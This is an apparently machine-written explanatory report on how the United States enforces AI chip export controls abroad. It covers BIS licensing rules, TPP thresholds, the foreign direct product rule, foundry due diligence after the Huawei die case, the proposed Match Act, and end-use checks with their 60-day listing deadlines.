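# Enforcing AI chip and computing controls across borders

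## AI chips, export controls and the limits of a state's authority abroad

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical information to certain foreign countries or buyers. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to goods with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, the United States has also applied them to the specialised chips that train and run advanced AI systems, chiefly to limit the computing power that companies and military bodies in China can obtain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules.

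Many of the chips never enter the United States. Companies make them in Asia, build them into servers there or in North America, and sell the servers to data centres on several continents. Chip controls are difficult to enforce mostly because someone can break a US rule in a warehouse or data centre that US officials may not enter without the local government's agreement.

### The route of one AI server

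One example is a server that holds eight Nvidia H100 chips and ends up in a data centre in Malaysia. The H100 dates from 2022 and is no longer Nvidia's best chip, but regulators and researchers still use it as a yardstick. Nvidia designs the chip in California but has no factory to make it, so TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, fabricates it in Taiwan by building up the circuits on silicon wafers. TSMC then packages the chip by mounting the processor on a common base beside stacks of fast memory, most of which come from South Korea. Packaging also happens mainly in Taiwan, though specialist assembly and test companies elsewhere in Asia do some of it.

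A server maker then fits eight finished chips into a chassis with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Most large server makers are Taiwanese, with plants in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States, and some assembly takes place in Southeast Asia. A distributor or server brand resells the machine, often through a Singapore office that issues the invoice while the goods go elsewhere. Finally, a data centre operator supplies power and cooling, and either uses the server or rents out time on it, possibly to a customer in another country.

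Only a handful of companies can fabricate and package an advanced AI chip, but many can resell or host one. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written rules for both ends of this supply chain, but it has the least visibility into resellers and hosts, and a lot of hardware has gone to them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says that as the US tightened its controls on China, observers began to cite Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand as top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, well above what the size of their economies would suggest.

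### Exports, licences and lists

US law distinguishes between exports, reexports and in-country transfers of controlled items. BIS's *Part 734* defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, and a reexport as a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country.

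The Malaysian server can go through all of these. If a plant in California assembles it, shipping it to Malaysia is an export. If the plant is in Taiwan, the shipment is a reexport, even though the server has never been in the United States. The server can still be subject to US export law under the foreign direct product rule, which covers some goods made abroad with US technology. If the Malaysian owner passes it to a different user across town, that is an in-country transfer, and BIS may require permission even though the server has not crossed a border. A later shipment to China would be another reexport. Renting time on a server that stays in place does not fit any of the definitions well. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as longstanding BIS policy that remote access to cloud services is not, by itself, an export.

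A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* distinguishes between an item being "subject to the EAR" and needing a licence. An item within US jurisdiction needs a licence only if another part of the regulations requires one because of what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it or what they will do with it. BIS also announces in advance how it will treat types of application. It refuses those under a "presumption of denial" except in unusual cases, and weighs those under "case-by-case review" on their individual facts.

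The Entity List is the main tool for restricting a named recipient. It names foreign companies, research institutes, government bodies and individuals that may not receive controlled items without a licence. BIS first published it in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction. It later added conduct contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests as grounds for listing, so a company can be listed without having broken any export rule. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), the licence requirement applies whether the listed party is the buyer, the freight forwarder or the final user, and the most common policy on applications is a presumption of denial. An entry can also cover an address known as a diversion point, so that exporters need a licence to send controlled items to any company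 there, whatever its name.

The same guidance tells exporters that a listing does not automatically extend to a separately incorporated subsidiary, which leaves room for a listed company to buy through one. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule that extended listings to affiliates, but later suspended it. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Unless BIS has renewed the suspension, the rule is back in force and the older guidance is out of date.

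Country groups restrict exports by place rather than by named party. Country Group D:5 consists of the countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts their number at 22, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. The chip rules name Macau separately. Several of those rules also consider where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, as well as the delivery address. Under those rules, a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm counts as Chinese, wherever the server is located.

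### Measuring computing power

BIS needs a number to decide which chips are powerful enough to control. The one it uses is total processing performance, or TPP: a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits that the chip uses to represent each number it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so

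989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast and the product is the same, which is the reason for multiplying by bit length at all: a maker cannot raise or lower the score just by quoting speed at a different precision. (Nvidia's sales material also gives a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the calculations. TPP leaves that assumption out.)

Computing power can then be stated in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply it. For example, BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access applies above 12,000,000 TPP. Dividing by the H100's 15,832 TPP gives about 758 chips, close to the "about 750" that The Vanguard USA relays. With eight chips per server, the 95th server exceeds the threshold.

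The conversion is convenient but rough, because TPP measures arithmetic performance but not how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, which often limits a model's speed in use. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same TPP as the H100, but its considerably higher memory bandwidth makes it more capable in practice. BIS has accounted for memory bandwidth in some rules. Its January 2026 rule on sales to China, for example, capped both memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes per second) and TPP (21,000).

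### The US chip rules since 2022

The rules have changed direction more than once.

- October 2022: BIS introduced broad controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chip-making equipment, aimed primarily at China and Macau.
- October 2023: after a year in which it had seen Chinese entities use third countries to divert or reach restricted items, BIS extended the controls to less powerful chips and to more destinations, among them Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, as Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) recounts.
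- January 2025: in its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and added a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.
- May 2025: two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, though Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) notes that it left the earlier controls alone.
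- January 2026: BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for direct US exports to China and Macau of chips at roughly the level of the H200.
- November 2026: BIS extended the controls to chips in foreign data centres that serve companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

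Both the October 2023 and the November 2026 rules added countries on the ground that chips were being diverted through them. In the 2026 rule, BIS cited "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in the five countries it named. Southeast Asia's import figures are consistent with diversion but don't prove it. Until November 2026, most of the industry read the rules as allowing companies in China to rent computing power in Malaysian data centres, and an operator who bought chips to serve such tenants would raise Malaysian imports just as a smuggler would. National Law Review suggests that both were happening. Distinguishing between them requires finding out where the chips are and who is using them.

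### Making law about conduct abroad, and enforcing it there

International law distinguishes a state's jurisdiction to prescribe from its jurisdiction to enforce. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make rules that apply to people and conduct, and it can extend well beyond the state's borders. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to make those rules effective by physical or official means, such as searching a building, seizing a machine or arresting a suspect. A state cannot exercise this authority beyond its borders unless the other state consents or a rule of international law permits it.

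The classic statement comes from the 1927 *Lotus* case in the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. A French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided on the high seas with a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, and eight Turkish nationals died. Turkey prosecuted a French officer, Lieutenant Demons. France argued that Turkey could not try a foreigner for something he did outside Turkish territory unless international law specifically authorized it. Turkey replied that it could do so as long as international law did not prohibit it.

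The Court agreed with Turkey. In the text that WorldCourts reproduces, it held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it. But international law leaves states "a wide measure of discretion" to legislate about acts that took place elsewhere, or to hear cases about them in their own courts, subject to particular prohibitions.

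The second half was disputed from the start. *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore* records that the judges divided six to six and that the President's casting vote decided the case. *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* denies that a state's criminal law can have any binding effect outside its own territory. Lawyers since have generally wanted some genuine link between a state and the conduct it regulates, and a foreign government that dislikes US controls can argue that a chip made in Taiwan and sold in Malaysia has too weak a link to the United States. This dispute does not help an inspector who wants to work abroad, because both sides accept the limit on enforcement. Loder wanted to restrict the reach of national law more than the majority did, and he gave foreign officers no more room to act.

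Congress has authorised the Commerce Department to investigate abroad, demand information and carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that an item is where the exporter declared it would be. Congress can permit US officers to travel and ask questions, but it can't give them a right to be let in. American law recognises this limit, though its wording leaves some slack. BIS (2020) has undertaken that its officials will act with due care in a foreign jurisdiction and, "to the extent possible", consistently with the host's laws.

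The United States is left with the powers it can use at home. It can fine or prosecute a seller who comes within its reach (Turkey could try Demons because it had him in custody), refuse the next licence, or put a foreign company on the Entity List so that its suppliers stop shipping. These measures can hurt, but they all depend on somebody first learning what happened to the chips.

Under the January 2026 rule, an exporter who wants a licence to sell H200-class chips to China must have an independent laboratory in the United States test each shipment, and the Chinese recipient must vet its own customers so that barred users cannot reach the chips remotely. Morgan Lewis lists both among the conditions for approval. BIS can check the laboratory's work as it would any other activity on US soil. But it needs Chinese consent, or evidence from some other source, to verify that the recipient turns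 barred users away, because the vetting happens in China.

### Refusal, delay and incapacity

One reason foreign officials may be unable to inspect a chip is that the host government refuses to allow it. They then cannot enter the data centre or open the container, and local law does not require the owner to answer their questions. A refusal yields no information about the chips, but the exporting state knows about it and can take it into account when considering the next licence application.

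A government that agrees slowly, or agrees to some requests and not others, is harder to deal with. A few people with a van can move a server, so a visit that the host arranges weeks ahead shows only what was in the room that day. If the host also chooses the sites, inspectors learn very little about the ones it left out, even from ten clean visits. The term "refusing state" covers this behaviour as well as outright denial, because in both cases the government prevents timely and unrestricted inspection.

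Other governments are willing to cooperate but cannot do much. Their customs officers may have no legal power to hold a shipment because it breaches another country's export law. They may also have no record of which data centres hold which chips, or too few trained staff to inspect the crates. Threats are a poor remedy because these governments lack legislation, staff and equipment. But Washington can find it hard to tell an overstretched government from a reluctant one, since both may carry out few inspections and reply late, and a reluctant government has an incentive to claim that it is short of staff. The same country may also help with cargo in its ports but not with the data centres of a large foreign investor.

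One way to tell the two apart is to look at what a government does about the gaps it complains of. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Officials who inspect the data centres can then compare what they find with what was disclosed.

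## How a US licence requirement follows a chip across borders

Suppose TSMC fabricates an Nvidia chip in Taiwan, a contract manufacturer builds it into a server in Malaysia, and a distributor sells the server to a company in Thailand. US law still applies to the hardware, even if nobody who handles it is American, because TSMC used American technology to make the chip.

### From a Taiwanese factory to a Thai buyer

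The legal basis is the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, section 734.9(h) of the EAR. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets two conditions. First, the product must be of a controlled type, mainly an advanced AI chip (classification 3A090) or a computer or board that contains one. Second, it must derive from US technology, either as the "direct product" of controlled technology or software, such as American design software, or by coming from a plant in which a "major component" is itself the product of US technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one American-designed machine on the line can be enough. Leading foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) all use machines from US toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

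Before the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, section 734.9(h) applied only if the seller knew that the chip was going to certain countries, or to a company headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The section now covers every destination, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this worldwide scope when it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. The Taiwanese chip is therefore subject to US law wherever it goes, but whether anyone needs a licence can change at each step.

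1. TSMC ships the chip to Malaysia. This reexport has needed a licence since 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that an exception for manufacturing such hardware remains available in some circumstances.
2. The Malaysian plant builds the chip into a server. The EAR generally leave alone foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of US content (the *de minimis* rule). But a chip that is already subject to the EAR remains so inside a foreign-made board or server, so assembly does not release it.
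3. The distributor sells the server to Thailand. This is a second reexport, and it too needs a licence, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, in which case the seller reports the sale to BIS instead. If the ultimate parent is Chinese, the sale needed a licence even before November 2026.
4. The Thai buyer passes the server to another company in Bangkok. For this in-country transfer, the buyer is the one who must get permission.

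Each person who ships or transfers the server is responsible for that step, whatever their nationality. The original exporter's licence does not cover a later sale it did not describe, and a later owner cannot defend itself by saying it had no part in the first sale. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving intent.

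A Malaysian assembler may not know which machines TSMC used. BIS offers a model certificate that a supplier can use to tell its customer that an item would be subject to the EAR if it went to certain places or users. The certificate is voluntary, and BIS warns that it expects companies to make other checks as well.

### What a seller has to know

Some licence requirements depend only on the destination. A distributor that ships a controlled server to Thailand without a licence breaks the rules even if it thought Thailand was exempt. Other requirements depend on who will use the item or for what, and these generally apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden user or use.

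National Law Review explains that "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, which is broader than the ordinary meaning. The regulations let BIS infer that awareness when someone consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A distributor that gets a $50 million order from a month-old Thai company and doesn't ask who owns it may "know" about a Chinese parent it never identified.

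The November 2026 rule goes further for sales to data centres. If a data centre refuses or is unable to provide enough information about its customers, BIS will presume that the seller has knowledge, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. BIS can establish this without inspecting the data centre. The rule does not help much against a convincing lie, because a seller that asked the right questions and received plausible, well-documented but false answers has a decent defence, even though the chips have reached users who should not have them.

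### The headquarters test and the disputed year

BIS introduced the headquarters test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. From 17 November 2023, sellers needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that was headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered there, wherever the company itself was located.

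The dispute about whether this test lapsed arose from a redrafting of the regulations. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS originally placed the test in section 744.23, among the controls on end use. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved it, for the most powerful chips, into section 742.6 as part of a new worldwide licence requirement. As the law firm Pillsbury recounts, BIS promised in a May 2025 press release not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but this left the text of the regulations unchanged. The test for those chips was therefore in a provision that BIS had publicly said it would largely not enforce.

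A year later, critics concluded that the test had ended with it. On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). It alleged that Chinese companies abroad could now buy the best chips without restriction. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called it "a HUGE problem" and blamed BIS's decision not to enforce.

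BIS replied on Sunday 31 May with a one-page notice confirming that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement. It argued that the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule had never covered sales to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. In June, BIS added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance covered servers and other items containing the chips as well as the bare chips.

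BIS has the better case on the text of the regulations. The requirement was never removed, and a 2025 Mondaq article had already interpreted the May announcement as leaving the earlier controls in place. But Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes an ambiguity created by the rollback, and Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that administration officials argued over whether they had left a gap. The rule could have been in force while some sellers acted as if it were not. Tech Times puts the gap at nearly 18 months, but May 2025 to May 2026 is little more than 12 months.

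The number of chips Chinese subsidiaries bought that year is poorly known. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) cites a single source, who told the South China Morning Post that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands. The article's headline refers to chips but its text refers to servers, an eightfold difference for ordinary eight-chip servers. The article also suggests that the subsidiaries' purchases might explain a 366% rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia, but rentals to Chinese customers could explain it too. It is plausible that the subsidiaries made large purchases, but the figure should carry very little weight.

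In the notice, BIS told genuine data centre operators that, until further notice, the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing hardware they already had. Sellers face more legal risk because, on BIS's reading, any unlicensed sale to a Chinese subsidiary since November 2023 broke the rules. The notice directed companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations.

### Control at the foundry

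The few companies that can fabricate or package an advanced AI chip are mostly in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, whose governments cooperate on export controls. These companies are also well known, with long-term customers and factories that cost tens of billions of dollars, so they cannot close and reopen under another name. If a foundry declines an order, the chip is never made, so no one has to trace it later.

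But the foundry has to know whose chip it is making, and in one case TSMC did not. In 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, found a die made by TSMC in an Ascend 910B, an AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei. (A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits.) Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019 and could not lawfully have ordered the die. The dies had gone through intermediaries. The best known is Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered from TSMC in its own name. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and BIS added the company to the Entity List in January 2025.

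Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that government sources put the total at more than two million Ascend 910B dies, all of which Huawei had by then. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 910C, uses two of these dies, so two million would make about a million chips. Allen's industry sources said that roughly three quarters still worked after packaging, which leaves about 750,000. The count depends on unnamed officials, but even half that number would be a serious failure at the point in the supply chain where control is supposed to be strongest.

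BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule reversed the starting assumption, so a foundry or packaging company must now presume that a logic chip made on the "16/14 nanometer node" or a more advanced process is a controlled AI chip for data centres, unless someone shows otherwise. (A node is a generation of manufacturing process, and smaller numbers are newer.) BIS's April 2026 notice (BIS, 2026) lists three ways to overcome the presumption, which involve designers approved by BIS, packaging companies approved by BIS, and "authorized" designers that meet set criteria. A foundry or approved packager could also vouch for the finished chip itself, for example by confirming that it had too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor.

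In November 2026 BIS narrowed these ways of clearing a chip. A foundry or packager can no longer clear a chip by attesting to its characteristics if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, another country in certain restricted groups, or one of the five newly controlled countries. In general, the designer itself must be approved or authorized. A company like Sophgo could previously have tried to pass off a large chip as a small one, but clearance now depends first on the company's own status. The change also affects designers in friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized, so their shipments face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

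Within days of the rule, TSMC put several shipments on hold to review them, for Chinese and non-Chinese designers alike, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that TSMC had not confirmed the pause, and neither article gives the number of shipments. If the report is right, a US rule stopped goods in Taiwan without US inspectors having to travel there. At least for a while, it also stopped goods it was not meant to stop, since phones, televisions and cars contain chips made on these nodes. A source told Nikkei that many start-ups in Asia would face delays.

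### Chips made inside China

These rules do not prevent a Chinese foundry from making chips for a Chinese customer. The US claims some legal authority over such production, since a Chinese plant that runs on American machines can meet the "major component" condition. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS warned in May 2025 that using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Huawei Ascend models, risked breaking US export controls and could lead to prison or fines. A data centre in Guizhou that buys from Huawei and sells to Chinese customers has little reason to heed that warning, though a bank in Frankfurt might.

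Washington and its allies can still restrict chipmaking machinery. These controls have made Chinese production slow and expensive but haven't stopped it. China's largest foundry, SMIC, makes AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950 with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the more advanced extreme-ultraviolet machines, and the Netherlands has barred their sale to China since 2019. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) cites an estimate that China's stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to 340 or more. It also reports that only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work when SMIC makes advanced chips with DUV, against a usual 80%, so SMIC needs about twice as many wafers for the same number of chips.

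The US tightened its equipment rules in December 2024 by applying the foreign direct product idea again. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that two new rules reached foreign-made chipmaking tools containing any US-origin chip, and that BIS told exporters to presume every foreign-made tool contained one. One rule covered a short list of tools for any buyer in China. The other covered nearly all remaining tools, but only for named factories that BIS linked to advanced production.

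In practice, Washington let the Netherlands and Japan apply their own rules, which are looser on servicing. American toolmakers may not service their machines in advanced Chinese plants, but the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still may, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Lithography machines need regular maintenance, parts and software updates. A country that refuses inspectors may therefore still need to admit repair engineers, which gives the engineers' government some influence over machines already there.

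The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or Match Act, introduced in both chambers of Congress in April 2026, is an attempt to close this gap. According to *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, published by Tom's Hardware that spring, the bill would ban exports of immersion DUV machines to anywhere in China and restrict all plants of five named companies: SMIC, Huawei, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and the foundry Hua Hong. It would cover new subsidiaries automatically. US officials would have 150 days to persuade allies to adopt equivalent controls. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, adds that they could extend this by up to 90 days under certain conditions. After that, the Commerce Department would have to impose the restrictions on foreign suppliers directly.

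As of early December 2026 the Act is not law. Eastland reports in Business Standard that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so enactment is likely, though both chambers must still vote and the president must sign. The negotiators also softened the part on servicing, so that companies such as ASML would need US permission to maintain restricted machines instead of facing an outright ban. That may not be much of a concession, since the Senate text that Zhang describes also used licences, with a policy of denying them.

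The Dutch government opposes the bill, and its foreign minister said so on a visit to Beijing in November. The economic objections are substantial. According to the Hindustan Times article, China makes about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and could not expand that production without new DUV machines. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has already grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter, and a wider ban would give Chinese chipmakers more reason to switch to them. A pseudonymous lithography specialist cited in the article warns that if ASML stopped servicing its machines, a Chinese rival could hire its local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them. These objections concern the harm the controls could do and how long they would work, but they do not show that China could replace ASML's machines soon.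 In the short run, China's dependence on those machines is the strongest hold that outsiders have over its chip production.

### Who can be punished

ASML would probably obey a US order that its own government disliked, because it makes its machines' light sources in San Diego and depends on other American suppliers. TSMC is similarly exposed because most of its revenue comes from American customers, it has factories in Arizona, and it cannot run its plants without American equipment. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more over the Huawei dies. A Malaysian server maker has fewer American assets, but it would lose its business if Nvidia stopped supplying it. Even a distributor with no American suppliers may need a bank that handles dollars, and its directors may want to travel to countries that would extradite them to the United States.

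The Thai buyer may have none of these ties. If it is a shell company with a rented office, a local bank account and a director who never leaves the region, the US cannot collect a fine from it. BIS can put it on the Entity List, but by then it may have completed the one transaction its owners created it for, and registering another company is cheap. Prosecutors can charge the director, but they may never be able to make an arrest.

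Many of the rules put duties on companies further up the supply chain because BIS can do little to a shell company. It requires the distributor to find out who owns the shell, and the foundry to presume that an unknown designer's chip needs a licence. This works as long as a company that US penalties would hurt still holds the chip and can tell a real customer from a front. Once a server containing the chip passes to a buyer with no American ties, the licence requirement still applies, but enforcing it depends on the government of the country where the server is.

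## Inspections abroad and what happens when a state refuses them

If a server's buyer is one that US penalties cannot effectively punish, BIS may still learn of a violation from an informer or an unusual trade record. Otherwise, officials have to visit in person, which is called an end-use check. BIS makes some of these checks before it decides on a licence, to confirm that the buyer exists and is what it claims to be, and others after delivery, to confirm that the goods arrived and are still where they should be.

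### How an end-use check works

According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026), a BIS specialist first searches shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky goods, buyers or destinations. The auditors interviewed the eight specialists who had chosen the Russia-related checks and found that their methods differed widely. One looked at transactions up to 12 months old, another went back five years, and most did not know about or did not use the document that sets BIS's priorities. The choice of companies to visit therefore depended a good deal on the specialist. The specialists sifted millions of records largely by hand, in spreadsheets.

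The specialist then notifies the host government, the company or both, and the inspecting officer arranges a date through the US embassy and the local authorities. In China the Ministry of Commerce controls the scheduling. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that the ministry routinely "constrained" checks while she was in government and sometimes gave BIS officials only half a day.

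The visits are usually made by export control officers, BIS officials posted abroad who each cover one country and some of its neighbours. For countries that no officer covers, BIS sends a "Sentinel team" of two agents from the United States. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), such a team usually completes 25 to 30 checks a week. At five or six a day, the agents have little time to do more than confirm that a company exists and has the goods.

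Before the visit, the specialist tries to get the exporter's paperwork: the licence and its conditions, the export declaration, the bill of lading or air waybill, the invoice, and pictures of the product. The officer asks the recipient to produce the item and explain what it is for. For AI servers, serial numbers are the best thing to compare. Those on the exporter's list should match the label on each chassis and the number Nvidia's management software shows for each chip. But labels come off, and the data centre's own staff run the software, so an inspector who wants to be sure has to pick the machine, have it opened, and perhaps watch it run a test calculation.

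The officer recommends one of three ratings, and a BIS supervisor decides. The table's last column gives the Inspector General's count of Russia-related checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

| Rating | Meaning | What BIS staff should do next | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The recipient is using the item as the licence and the rules require | Nothing further | 544 |
| Unfavourable | There are signs of diversion, unauthorised use or another violation | Add the company to an internal watch list and open an investigative lead | 38 |
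| Unverified | The officer could not finish the check, for example because the company had vanished or refused access | Add the company to the watch list and consider it for the Unverified List | 94 |

After an unfavourable check, BIS may also refuse later licences or propose adding the company to the Entity List, and it sends agents to ask the exporter what it knew.

BIS told the auditors that the checks were effective because almost 20% had a result other than favourable. But most of those were unverified, and fewer than 6% of the checks found signs of a violation. Neither rate describes exports in general, because the specialists were looking for the riskiest shipments.

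The follow-up was poor. None of the 29 unverified checks in fiscal 2022 put a company on the Unverified List, and only 8 of the 65 in fiscal 2023 did. In one case, a company supposedly receiving goods in Hong Kong had no premises there and ignored the request for a check. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody submitted the nomination. Supervisors blamed staff turnover. BIS's records were also incomplete. Of the 157 checks the auditors reviewed, 111 were missing supporting evidence in the case system. For seven, staff could not even find the trip report.

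### The two 60-day clocks

Until October 2022, a government that did not want a check could simply fail to schedule it. Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of export enforcement, changed the consequences with a memorandum dated 7 October 2022 and titled "Addressing Foreign Government Prevention of End-Use Checks". It works like this:

1. BIS asks for a check. If 60 days pass and the host government's inaction has prevented it, BIS generally begins the process of adding the company to the Unverified List.
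2. If the host government prevents the check for another 60 days after the listing, BIS begins the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

For companies already on the Unverified List, the second countdown began on the day of the memo, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, and ended on 6 December.

The Unverified List makes it harder, but not impossible, for a company to get goods covered by US export law. BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) explains that exporters cannot use licence exceptions (standing permissions to ship certain goods without an individual licence) for a listed company. They must also get a signed statement from the company before sending it goods that need no licence, and file an electronic record of every shipment of physical goods covered by US export law. The Entity List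 is much more restrictive because suppliers need licences to ship to a listed company, and BIS usually refuses them.

BIS also had to change its regulations, because the company in such a case may have done nothing wrong. The amended text allows BIS to list a company for circumstances "that may be outside of its own control", such as a host government's sustained refusal to cooperate. BIS argues, correctly, that it cannot rule out diversion at a company it cannot visit, but it is also plainly using the memo to apply pressure. The United States cannot penalise China's Ministry of Commerce for ignoring a request, so it threatens a Chinese company that can complain to the ministry.

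The rules for getting off the lists add to the pressure. One BIS official can remove a company from the Unverified List once it shows it is legitimate. A committee of officials from several departments can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote but can remove it only by unanimous vote. A company that misses the second deadline therefore cannot count on leaving the Entity List as soon as its government allows the inspection.

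On the day of the memo, BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List, including the memory maker YMTC and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It removed nine others after verifying them.

### What changed in China

Within weeks, affected Chinese organisations were asking US officials for checks, sources told Pan of the South China Morning Post. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022) reports that BIS head Alan Estevez said at a public event on 6 December, the day the first deadline expired, "We are seeing better behavior". That month BIS took 27 more names off the Unverified List after verifying them, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*.

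Axelrod told a Senate committee in mid-2023 that China had not "scheduled a single end-use check for us in over two years" before the policy, and that BIS had completed more than 90 in the seven months since, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023). Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) reports that in January 2024 his deputy, Kevin Kurland, put the total for the policy's first year at over 130. Caixin Global's *US Commerce Department Verifies More Chinese Trade Entities After Policy Shift* (2024) reports that Axelrod gave the same figure a week later, but for the nearly 16 months since October 2022.

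The pace of checks fell on either reading. The first seven months averaged about 13 checks a month. The next 40 or so took five months (eight a month) if Kurland was exact, and about nine months (closer to four a month) if Axelrod was. A backlog of companies desperate to get off the list would explain the early rush.

The end of pandemic restrictions could also explain the change. China had closed borders and lockdowns during the two years without checks, and The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024) dates the improvement from the end of the lockdowns. Some of the increase would probably have come without the memo, but the memo probably explains most of it. The Chinese organisations that asked for checks in November 2022 did so while the restrictions were still in force, and Estevez spoke a day before Beijing announced its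 main relaxation of them. Nikakhtar's complaints also cover her whole time in government, which began well before the pandemic.

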